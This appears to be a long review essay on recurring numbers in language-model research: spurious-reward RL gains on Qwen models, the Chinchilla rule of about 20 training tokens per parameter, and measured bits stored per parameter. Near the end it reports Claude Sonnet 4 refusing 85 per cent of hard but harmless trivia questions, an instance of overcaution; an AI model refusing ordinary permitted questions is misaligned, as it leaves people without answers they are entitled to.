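These results suggest that the starting score was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made this argument about seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. They found that many of the papers' starting scores were much lower than those in official releases and standardized evaluations. In several cases the trained model scored below a properly tested untrained one. They suspected faults in the prompts, the answer parsing and the settings for generating text. But they compared published figures and did not retest the trained models, so better settings might have raised those scores too.

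Researchers often wrap each question in a *chat template*, a set of markers that show where a user's message begins and ends. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained only to continue text, never with a template. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the template raised the scores of this model and a similar one by about 20 to 28 points, depending on the model and the sampling method. The other models' scores, including Llama's, changed by less than 5 points.

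| Change to the Qwen model | Training needed | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Start each answer with a sentence about Python | No | 15.0 |
| Use an irrelevant prompt | No | 19.4 |
| Remove the chat template (two Qwen models) | No | about 20 to 28 |
| Train with random rewards | Yes | 21.4 |
| Train with correct rewards | Yes | 29.1 |

Random rewards therefore raised the score about as much as a better prompt did, and Wu and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent gain comes from the model adapting to the template. This also helps explain why Llama didn't benefit, since the template had lowered its score only a little. Adaptation to the template is the best-supported account of the size of the gain, but it doesn't explain how the untrained model could answer so many of the problems.

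### Memorized problems

Some of that ability came from contamination, as on the coding benchmarks. Wu and colleagues showed models the first 60 per cent of each problem and let them continue. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6 per cent of problems and correctly answered 53.6 per cent from the partial text alone. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On LiveMathBench, a newer set, neither model completed any of the problems.

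Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's training data. Correct rewards improved its results steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined its arithmetic. They conclude that contamination is the main cause of the gains on MATH-500. But long sums with awkward fractions are also a different task from contest problems, and the learned behaviors that help the model on contest problems may not apply to them.

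Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorization inside the model. They tracked *perplexity*, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. During training that rewarded wrong answers, the Qwen model's perplexity fell on the right answers to MATH-500 problems but rose on the full text of problem and answer. In Llama, both rose. The team also traced the new right answers largely to a few middle layers, and could strengthen or weaken the effect by adjusting parts of the network in those layers.

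This is good evidence that memory plays a part, but the design inflates the estimate of how much. Yan and colleagues treated a question as memorized if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, although adapting to the template would also produce that change. They also found a small improvement on LiveMathBench, mostly on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They attribute it to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

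The results on another of their benchmarks, MinervaMath, are harder to explain by memory alone. They chose it as a contaminated set because its score, like MATH-500's, had changed so much. But in Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.37 per cent of its problems, about as few as on the clean sets. Unless the model remembers answers without remembering the questions word for word, a large gain on MinervaMath needs another explanation.

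### Why random rewards move the model at all

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues point out that random rewards should not push a model in any particular direction, because every version of the model earns the same average reward from a coin toss. They tested four training methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The two that faithfully follow the average reward left the model's score flat. The other two, GRPO and the related method PPO, changed it substantially, and GRPO raised it in one run and lowered it in another.

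GRPO and PPO both use *clipping*, which limits how far one round of training can change a token's probability, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6. For a token with a probability of 0.85, they are 0.68 and 1.02, but no probability can exceed 1. Clipping can therefore stop training from lowering a likely token's probability further but never from raising it, so the model does more of what it already tends to do.

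Shao and colleagues found no robust gain when they turned clipping off, although individual runs varied a lot. The first version of their paper left the exact mechanism to later work. By February 2026, the revised abstract presented clipping as the explanation.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got nearly the opposite result with the same model. The model's score often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also calculated that clipping, which affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, was at least 17 times weaker than the ordinary training signal.

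That ratio doesn't settle the question, because the ordinary signal from random rewards averages out to zero, while the effect of clipping may accumulate. After *n* independent steps, random pushes of size 17 add up to about 17√*n*, while steady pushes of size 1 add up to *n*. The steady pushes catch up after 17², or 289, steps, and Shao and colleagues trained for 300. The effect of clipping may be smaller than this bound or less steady, but even a small bias can matter over a long run. The conflicting experiments are a stronger reason for doubt than the ratio.

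Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. Suppose *n* of a model's *G* answers to a problem are right. By their formulas, correct rewards give the right answers a total push of

*n*(*G* − *n*) / *G*,

and random rewards reduce this push by an average of *n*(*G* − *n*) / *G*. The loss is exactly as large as the push, so nothing is left on average, however strong the model is. The formulas do explain why training is steadier when most answers are right, but not why the score should rise.

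Chen and colleagues' experiments are more persuasive. A version of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned from a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, before training broke down. This result shows that the effect isn't unique to Qwen models, but it doesn't rule out contamination, because they acknowledge that both the original Llama and the stronger model showed signs of contamination on MATH-500.

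*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, treats the dispute as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

### Random rewards on new problems

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic problems to avoid memorized answers. They compared two saved versions of the model OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of its general training and one from shortly after it switched to more selective, task-focused text. They trained both versions on the same saved answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each set of answers.

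| Source of the answers | Version trained | Starting score | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from identical answers and rewards, so the difference must lie in the model. But the best scores give a misleading picture of a typical run. The run that reached 80.0 per cent gained 66.5 points, which accounts for about 4.2 points of its row's 4.5-point average gain. The other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points on average. Gains were more widespread in the last row, where the 15 runs other than the best still gained nearly 12 points on average.

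In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens and trained an even later version of the model, which started at 20.5 per cent. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5 per cent on real problems. When the whole prompt was random, no run got above 23 per cent. The model can't have learned arithmetic from meaningless questions and random rewards, so it must already have had most of the ability that its starting score didn't reflect. The instruction also specified how to write the final answer, so some of the rise may come from better formatting.

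Models with the same low score can also differ in how much they improve with training. Two other versions of OLMo both scored 3.5 per cent on the arithmetic problems. After training with correct rewards, one reached 8.5 per cent in its best run and the other reached 55 per cent.

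## The rule of twenty training tokens per parameter

Most of the repeated numbers so far have come at least partly from how they were measured. The next one is a stronger candidate for a real constant. As a rule of thumb, a language model of any size makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing when it trains on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The number comes from experiments in 2022, and researchers have been rechecking it since.

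### Loss, size and data

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its *loss* is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. The loss falls smoothly as developers enlarge the model or train it on more text, and a formula that describes this decline is called a *scaling law*. A large model is usually too expensive to train twice, so developers fit the formula to small runs and use it to plan the large one.

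The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. For a model with *N* parameters that trains on *D* tokens, it is

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>.

*E* is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is from its limited training. Researchers estimate *E*, *A*, *B*, α and β from experiments.

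Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about *C* = 6*ND* arithmetic operations. For each token, making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and learning from the error takes about four more operations. With a fixed computing budget, a model twice as large can therefore train on only half as much text. The *compute-optimal* split between model size and text is the one that gives the lowest loss.

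### Deriving the ratio

Replacing *D* with *C*/(6*N*) leaves a formula in *N* alone:

*L* = *E* + *AN*<sup>−α</sup> + *B*(6*N*/*C*)<sup>β</sup>.

At the lowest point the slope is zero, which gives

α*A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> = β*B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>.

At this point, making the model 1 per cent larger lowers the loss by as much as the matching 1 per cent cut in text raises it. Solving for the two quantities gives

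*N* = *G*(*C*/6)<sup>β/(α+β)</sup> and *D* = (1/*G*)(*C*/6)<sup>α/(α+β)</sup>, with *G* = (α*A*/β*B*)<sup>1/(α+β)</sup>.

Dividing one by the other gives the number of tokens per parameter:

*D*/*N* = *G*<sup>−2</sup>(*C*/6)<sup>(α−β)/(α+β)</sup>.

The ratio is the same at every budget only if α = β. If α is larger, the ratio rises with the budget, and if β is larger, it falls. When the two are equal, the ratio is (*B*/*A*)<sup>1/α</sup>, so whether it is 20 or some other number depends on *A* and *B* as well as on α.

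Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, fitted the formula to 240 of the 2022 training runs and got *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these values *G*<sup>−2</sup> is about 69.9 and the exponent on *C*/6 is −0.0252. Here are the results for two budgets:

| Budget (operations) | Best model size | Best amount of text | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
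| 10<sup>21</sup> | 2.8 billion parameters | 60 billion tokens | 21.6 |
| 5.76 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 72 billion parameters | 1.33 trillion tokens | 18.4 |

The second budget is 576 times the first, but the best ratio is only 15 per cent lower.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had estimated instead that the best model size grows as *C*<sup>0.73</sup> and the best amount of text as *C*<sup>0.27</sup>. The ratio of tokens to parameters would then shrink as *C*<sup>−0.46</sup>, falling by about two thirds with each tenfold increase in compute. Developers accordingly spent most of their growing budgets on size. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens, or between one and two per parameter.

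Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best split in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and found which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and fitted a parabola to find the size with the lowest loss. Third, they fitted the formula above to all the runs. The ratios below come from their projections for two model sizes.

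| Method | Exponent for model size | Ratio at 1 billion parameters | Ratio at 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss across training curves | 0.50 | 20.2 | 21.2 |
| Parabolas at fixed budgets | 0.49 | 20.0 | 26.5 |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 27.1 | 94.1 |

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded from the three similar exponents that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. But only the first method gives a ratio that stays near 20 tokens per parameter, because small differences in an exponent add up over a long extrapolation.

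As a test, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about as much compute as Gopher and clearly outperformed it, scoring 67.6 per cent on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0. This is strong evidence that Gopher was too big for its training data, but comparing 20 tokens per parameter with 1 can't show that 20 is better than 10 or 40. In a smaller and somewhat more precise trial, at 10<sup>21</sup> operations, a model with about 21 tokens per parameter beat one with about 7, the size that Kaplan's law recommends.

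### Why Kaplan's exponents were different

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the *learning rate*, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team had used a schedule meant for very long runs, so their shorter runs ended before the rate had come down.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation by training models with 5 to 901 million parameters. They first approximately reproduced Kaplan's result, then corrected the procedure in stages. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text, for compute budgets spanning a factor of about 2,000.

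| Procedure | Exponent for model size | Range of best ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Also count the last layer | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Also lower the learning rate by the end of each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

Kaplan's team did not count the compute used by the last layer, which turns the network's activity into probabilities for the next token. This understated the total by about 10 per cent in the larger models and about 90 per cent in the smallest. The team also gave every model the same *warm-up*, the opening stretch of training when the learning rate climbs from near zero. It lasted 1.57 billion tokens, more than some small models should have seen in total, so those models needed extra tokens to get past it. Small models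 also made only a few hundred updates, because each update used a large fixed batch of text.

All three problems were worst in small models and made them appear to need more tokens per parameter than they did, so the best ratio seemed to fall as models grew. Hoffmann and colleagues' suspicion about the learning-rate schedule was mostly wrong, since correcting the end of the schedule moved the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571.

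The final step may have biased the result, because Porian and colleagues chose the settings for each model size by training at 20 tokens per parameter. The procedure that produced the flat ratio therefore used the expected answer. They acknowledge the problem, and a further analysis suggested that it had little effect. The best ratio was also 14 to 16, not 20, which would be surprising if the tuning had determined the result.

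Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, explained much of the gap without training any models. They simulated runs from the Chinchilla formula, using model sizes like Kaplan's and leaving out the token embeddings. The exponent came out close to 0.73. The number of embedding parameters grows roughly as the cube root of the rest, so embeddings make up most of a tiny model and very little of a large one. If a researcher ignores them, the exponent for very small models tends to

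β / (α/3 + β),

which is 0.76 with the values in the worked example. For large models it is β/(α + β), or 0.51. The same law can therefore produce either team's exponent, depending on the sizes tested and the parameters counted.

The two explanations are partly compatible. Kaplan's uncorrected exponent was 0.88. The commonly cited 0.73 already includes an adjustment for batch size, so Pearce and Song had a smaller gap to explain.

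### A hundred refits that barely moved

Hoffmann and colleagues' third method still gave a different result from their other two. Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 training runs from a chart in the 2022 paper. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its dot, and its loss from the dot's colour. They found that the published formula fitted these runs poorly. It gave an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while their own fit gave about 20.

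The 2022 paper had two faults. It rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the third term of the formula by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, its fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the program stop before it reached the best fit. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this.

The same fault made the estimate look too precise. To measure the uncertainty, Hoffmann and colleagues refitted the formula to 100 random samples of their data. The middle 80 per cent of the exponents lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues' interval was about 50 times as wide. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the original would require about 2,500 times as many runs, or some 600,000. The refits had agreed because the fitting program stopped so early that it hardly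 moved from its starting values.

*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reports that a separate extraction of the same chart gave an exponent of about 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide. Starting every refit from the finished fit reproduced the narrow interval.

Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit allows any ratio from 4 to 40 for budgets of 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more. It also excludes five runs that trained models on very little text for their size and had unusually high losses. They report that including those runs would give a ratio of 25.6, but the values they publish for that fit imply about 15 at 10<sup>21</sup> operations and 6 at Chinchilla's budget. Their published exponent for that fit, 0.512, also conflicts with the 0.567 given by its α and β. The five runs may well be faulty, but the ratio seems to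 depend on them more than the paper suggests.

### Counting the parameters three ways

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found another problem in the 2022 paper. Its listed model sizes differ from those that a standard formula gives for the listed designs, by an average of 7.4 per cent over 50 models and by as much as 15.2 per cent. Most of the listed sizes do match if each attention layer has five blocks of weights instead of the usual four.

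They refitted the scaling law with all three sets of sizes, and the best ratio stayed near 20 each time. Its slope, in tokens per parameter for each tenfold increase in compute, was as follows:

| Parameter count | Slope |
|---|---|
| Standard formula | −0.572 |
| Formula with five blocks | −1.049 |
| As listed in 2022 | −1.248 |

If compute increased a thousandfold, the ratio would fall by between 1.7 and 3.7. Schaeffer and colleagues caution against reading much into the differences between the slopes because the uncertainty is too large.

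They also distorted the model sizes to see what would change the result. Multiplying every size by the same factor raised or lowered the best ratio but kept it constant across budgets. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters made the ratio vary with budget, because it changes a small model's size proportionally more than a large one's. When they subtracted parameters, the best ratio fell as budgets grew. Leaving out embeddings has a similar effect, so this experiment supports Pearce and Song's explanation.

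Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still rely on the rule. Their results show that the counting problem they found hardly matters, but every fit used the same runs, with the same text, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and type of network. If another collection of text had a best ratio of 10, all three slopes would have come out exactly the same, and it would take new training runs to reveal the difference. The agreement between the two extractions of the chart has the same limit, since it shows mainly that both teams read the dots correctly.

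### Bias in parabola fits

Researchers can also draw wrong conclusions from new runs if they analyse them badly. The second of the 2022 methods has since become one of the most popular, and its users include Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) showed that this method can give wrong answers even on noise-free data.

The method treats the loss at a fixed budget as a parabola in log *N*. If *x* is the natural logarithm of a model's size divided by the best size, the part of the loss above *E* is really

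*p*e<sup>−α*x*</sup> + *q*e<sup>β*x*</sup>,

where *p* and *q* are the second and third terms of the formula at the best size. This curve is symmetric only if α = β. Otherwise one side is steeper, and the bottom of the fitted parabola shifts away from the true minimum. The shift is the same at every budget, so the exponents come out right but the ratio does not.

Czech and colleagues simulated runs using the formula published in 2022, with models from one sixteenth to 16 times the best size. The parabola method underestimated the best number of tokens at 10<sup>24</sup> operations by 5 per cent. When one exponent was three times the other, the error was 23 per cent. These errors make the ratio of tokens to parameters about 10 and 41 per cent too low, because too few tokens at a fixed budget also means too many parameters.

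Testing a narrower range of model sizes reduces this error but increases the error from centring the range on the wrong size, which can happen because researchers don't know the best size beforehand. If the centre is off by the same factor at every budget, only the level of the estimated ratio changes, but if that factor grows with the budget, the exponent is wrong too. In simulations that combined these problems, the predicted number of tokens was off by up to 35 per cent.

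The error was even larger in real data. On Meta's published runs for Llama 3, the parabola method gave about 60 per cent more tokens than a direct fit of the formula. Czech and colleagues estimate that following the parabola method would waste 6.5 per cent of the compute for the largest Llama 3 model, worth about $1.4 million. That model has 405 billion parameters and was trained with 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or about 39 tokens per parameter. If Meta chose this ratio with the parabola method, a direct fit would have given about 15.

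Their alternative is an easier way to fit the whole formula. For any α and β, ordinary least squares gives the best values of *E*, *A* and *B*, so the computer searches only for the two exponents. In 9,216 simulated experiments with noise, the worst error in the exponent for model size was 34 per cent with this method, 44 per cent with a careful version of the 2022 formula fit, and 716 per cent with parabolas. The first two methods were about equally accurate in a typical experiment.

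But a better method of fitting doesn't remove the uncertainty in the old data. Czech and colleagues also applied their method to 217 runs from the 2022 chart, all below 10<sup>21</sup> operations. The resulting values imply a best ratio of about 14 tokens per parameter at 10<sup>21</sup> operations and 6 at Chinchilla's budget, much like the fit that kept the five unusual runs.

All these methods also assume that the formula has the right form. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with another formula on the Farseer set of runs. The new formula's error was about half as large within the range of the data and a third as large for bigger models, though the two were almost equally accurate on the predictions furthest from the data.

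### Training far beyond the ratio

Developers train many current models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 1,900 per parameter. This is consistent with the rule, which minimizes training compute alone. A model also uses compute each time someone runs it, and a smaller model uses less.

The formula with Besiroglu and colleagues' values gives a rough estimate of the trade-off between compute for training and compute for use. An 8-billion-parameter model at 1,900 tokens per parameter trains on 15.2 trillion tokens. A compute-optimal model could reach the same loss with only 18 per cent as much training compute, but it would need about 34 billion parameters. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the larger model needs about four times as much compute to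 run. After processing about 12 trillion tokens, the smaller model has used less compute in total, including training. These figures extrapolate far beyond the runs used to fit the formula, none of which used more than about 500 billion tokens.

### Other data and other architectures

Experiments on other text have produced similar but not identical ratios. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) reports that about 20 tokens per parameter is close to optimal on the Pile, a public text dataset. Porian and colleagues found 14 to 16 on RefinedWeb and 11 to 22 on OpenWebText2. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, DeepSeek found that higher-quality text lowers the optimal ratio.

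The most useful evidence for 2025 and 2026 is a list of published exponents that Czech and colleagues compiled. Subtracting the exponent for model size from the exponent for text shows how fast the ratio of tokens to parameters changes, though the exponents don't give the ratio itself.

| Model | Exponent for model size | Exponent for text | Change in best ratio per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
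| OLMo, Transformer | 0.458 | 0.542 | +21% |
| OLMo, hybrid design | 0.492 | 0.508 | +4% |
| Transformer, from a study of xLSTM | 0.575 | 0.424 | −29% |
| xLSTM, a recurrent network | 0.547 | 0.417 | −26% |
| Diffusion language model | 0.589 | 0.411 | −34% |
| Multimodal model, language | 0.47 | 0.53 | +15% |
| Multimodal model, vision | 0.37 | 0.63 | +82% |
| Audio and text model | 0.367 | 0.579 | +63% |

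The first and third rows both describe Transformers, the standard type of language model, trained on web text. The best ratio would rise by almost 80 per cent in one and fall by about 65 per cent in the other if compute increased a thousandfold. Some of this disagreement may arise because the OLMo team fitted the formula and the xLSTM team used parabolas. The vision and audio results are further from a constant ratio, and there is no obvious reason why pictures or sound should have the same α and β as text.

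Twenty therefore looks like a real constant, but only for Transformers trained with well-tuned settings for about one pass over ordinary text. Even there, the measured values range from about 11 to the mid-twenties. Nothing in the theory makes 20 special. If both exponents are 0.35, the best ratio is 20 when *B* is 2.85 times *A*, and raising *B* by 10 per cent would move it to 26.

The rule is still useful because the loss changes very little near the best ratio. By Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, a developer with Chinchilla's budget who trained at half or twice that ratio would waste only about 4 per cent of the compute. These small differences in loss also make the best ratio hard to measure exactly.

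## Two measured constants for how much a parameter can store

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter concerns how much text a model should train on. Two teams have tried to measure how much of that text a model can hold. Both found that the amount is proportional to the number of parameters, but one measured about 2 bits per parameter and the other about 3.6.

A *bit* is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, and choosing among *n* such options takes log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits. If a person is equally likely to have attended any of 300 universities, knowing which one takes 8.2 bits. The constants are averages over all of a model's parameters, since no single parameter holds a particular fact. Each is the total information the model has about its training data divided by its number of parameters.

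### Counting facts about invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people. A program picked each person's gender, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random. The birth date alone has 67,200 possible values, or 16 bits, and the six facts together come to 47.6 bits. The program also drew names from a list of 160 million, so a model that has learned everything about *N* people stores

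*N* × (47.6 + log<sub>2</sub>(160,000,000 / *N*)) bits.

Partial knowledge counts too. A model that gives the right university a probability of 1 in 300 has learned none of the 8.2 bits. If that probability rises to one half, the model has learned 7.2 bits and is missing 1.

This total is a lower bound on the information in the weights. If training could produce a model that recites any one of 2<sup>*B*</sup> possible datasets, the weights must have at least 2<sup>*B*</sup> different settings, which takes *B* bits. Allen-Zhu and Li proved a version of this that allows for partial knowledge.

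They trained models in the style of GPT-2, with 1 million to 500 million parameters, on facts about up to 10 million people, and showed the models each fact 1,000 times. The best models at every size stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. At 2 bits, a model with 100 million parameters holds 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes. By the formula, that is enough to store all of these facts about roughly 3.8 million people.

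### Compressing random text

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) wanted to separate memorization from generalization. A model that correctly gives the value of 2<sup>100</sup> may have memorized it from the training text or worked it out. To rule out generalization, they trained models on sequences of random tokens, which contain no pattern to learn.

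Each sequence had 64 tokens, and each token was equally likely to be any of 2,048, which is 11 bits. A sequence therefore contains 704 bits. A model that has memorized some of the data can compress it, because a token it predicts with probability *p* takes only −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits to write down. For *n* sequences,

memorized bits = 704*n* − (sum of −log<sub>2</sub> *p* over all tokens).

Models completely memorized datasets that fit within their capacity. As the datasets grew, the memorized total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters would hold 360 million bits (45 megabytes), or about 511,000 sequences. This figure is an extrapolation, since the largest models in the random-data experiments had about 20 million parameters.

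### Why the two numbers need not conflict

Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts, so their total leaves out whatever capacity their models used to learn the English sentences around them. Morris and colleagues counted every token and trained for much longer on small datasets, showing each sequence in a set of 16,000 about 128,000 times. Both figures are lower bounds on what a network could store, because training may not find the best weights. Nobody seems to have used both methods on the same models, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributes to the gap between the two figures.

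A model may store a fact without being able to use it. Allen-Zhu and Li gave their models extra training on questions such as "What is Anya's birthday?" for half of the people, then asked about the other half. The models could answer questions about most of what they had stored, though accuracy fell by a factor of 1.2 in models at the limit of their capacity.

That result depended on varied wording. When each person had only one fixed biography, the models still stored nearly 2 bits per parameter. But earlier work by the same pair had found that models trained this way could answer almost none of the questions, so a model that stores 2 bits per parameter may be unable to use what it has stored.

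### What changes the values

The obvious upper limit is the number of bits the computer uses for each weight. Neither team's models came close to it.

| Models | Bits in each weight | Bits stored per parameter | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, as trained | 16 | 2 | 13% |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, rounded to 8 bits | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, rounded to 4 bits | 4 | 0.7 | 18% |
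| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit | 16 | 3.51 | 22% |
| Morris and colleagues, 32-bit | 32 | 3.83 | 12% |

In Morris and colleagues' experiments, doubling the precision raised capacity by only 9 per cent, so most of the extra bits added no storage. Their figures are averages over 16 designs. Individual 16-bit models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 bits per parameter, so the single figure of 3.6 doesn't show how much models vary.

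Training length matters more. With 100 exposures to each fact instead of 1,000, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about 1 bit per parameter. Morris and colleagues' results show a similar effect. On their two largest datasets, of 4 and 8 million sequences, one model reached only about 82 and 55 per cent of its plateau. At their usual training length, it would have seen each sequence about 500 and 250 times. (The totals they print are too small for the 8-million-parameter model they describe, so only the proportions are usable.)

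Architecture made little difference after 1,000 exposures. Models in the style of LLaMA and Mistral also stored about 2 bits per parameter, as did a GPT-2 without its MLP layers, the blocks that many researchers had thought held the facts. After 100 exposures, GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much as the LLaMA and Mistral designs. *Mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, lost little capacity. After 1,000 exposures, an ordinary model stored 1.3 times as much per parameter as one that used 8.8 per cent of its parameters at a time.

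Useless text had the largest effect. Allen-Zhu and Li made seven eighths of the training text biographies of people who appeared too rarely for the model to learn them. After 100 exposures to the useful facts, the models stored one twentieth as much useful information as they had without the useless text. Putting a special marker before each useful biography raised this to half. Ordinary web text also contains many details that appear only once or twice, so a commercial model may store far less than 2 bits of useful facts per parameter.

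### Newer measurements

A third team, Song and Ye (2026), used Morris and colleagues' general method in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* and measured a much lower capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter. They trained small two-layer models on short equations, each with one random label. Capacity again grew roughly linearly with model size. But Song and Ye counted only the label in each example, whereas Morris and colleagues counted all 64 tokens of a sequence.

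Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute that storage grows linearly with parameter count. They trained one-layer models on up to 49,920 random facts, with up to 40,000 exposures, and searched for the narrowest model that could learn every fact. That width grew only logarithmically with the number of facts. They attribute the earlier linear results to short training and too little tuning.

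Their result is about width, though, and they count separately the embedding table, which has a row for every entity and grew with the number of facts. The parameters outside the table grow only as (log *N*)², while *N* random facts with *n* possible answers contain *N* log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits. If each weight stores a fixed number of bits, a large enough set of facts can't fit in those parameters, so the table must hold much of the information. If its number of rows is proportional to *N*, both the table and the information grow as *N* log *N*, and the number of bits per parameter stays about constant.

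Morris and colleagues' results support counting the embedding table as parameters. They raised one model's vocabulary from 128 to 4,096 tokens, which enlarged its embeddings and more than doubled its size, and the model memorized about 3.2 more bits for each parameter added. Leaving embeddings out of the parameter count also distorted Kaplan's scaling law.

### Estimating the size of closed models

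Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their leading models. In April 2026, Bojie Li (not Allen-Zhu's co-author) proposed estimating these sizes from the obscure facts the models can reproduce. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, from the capital of Norway to the specialities of little-known computer scientists. A model cannot work out the answers by reasoning, so it must have stored any that it gives correctly.

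In the revised version of July 2026, Li fitted a line to 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

score = 0.159 × log<sub>10</sub>(billions of parameters) + constant.

The published estimates imply a constant of about 0.242. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 per cent, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters.

The estimate assumes that closed models were trained similarly to the open ones, so that the same score on these questions means the same size. It uses neither the 2-bit nor the 3.6-bit figure. A lower limit based on the storage constant would be too small to be useful, because at about 9 bits per fact, Li's figure for a founding year, all 1,400 answers would fit in about 6,300 parameters at 2 bits each.

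An error of one percentage point in the score changes the size estimate by 16 per cent, and an error of five points doubles it. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86 per cent of predictions were within a factor of 3. Nvidia's Nemotron-70B was estimated at about 490 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. At the top of the range, the line is fitted to open models of only two sizes, about 1 and 1.6 trillion parameters, so the estimate for GPT-5.5 lies well beyond the data.

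Refusals are a particular problem because a model that declines to answer scores the same as one that doesn't know. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85 per cent of questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its overall score was 21.5 points lower, a drop that corresponds on the line to a model about 22 times smaller. Li therefore treats the estimates for cautious models as lower limits.

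The first version had more basic faults. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reran its code and found that 131 of the questions (9.4 per cent) were ambiguous or had wrong answers. The scoring also differed from the original paper's description. Each wrong answer lost a point, so small models that guessed at hard questions should have had negative scores in the hard tiers, but the code raised these scores to zero. This flattened the line, so each extra point for a large model stood for many more parameters.

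| Analysis | Estimate for GPT-5.5 (trillions of parameters) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Li, April version | 9.7 | 3.2 to 29.0 |
| Sturb and LawrenceC's corrections | 1.5 | 0.3 to 8.3 |
| Li, July version | 4.7 | 1.5 to 15.1 |

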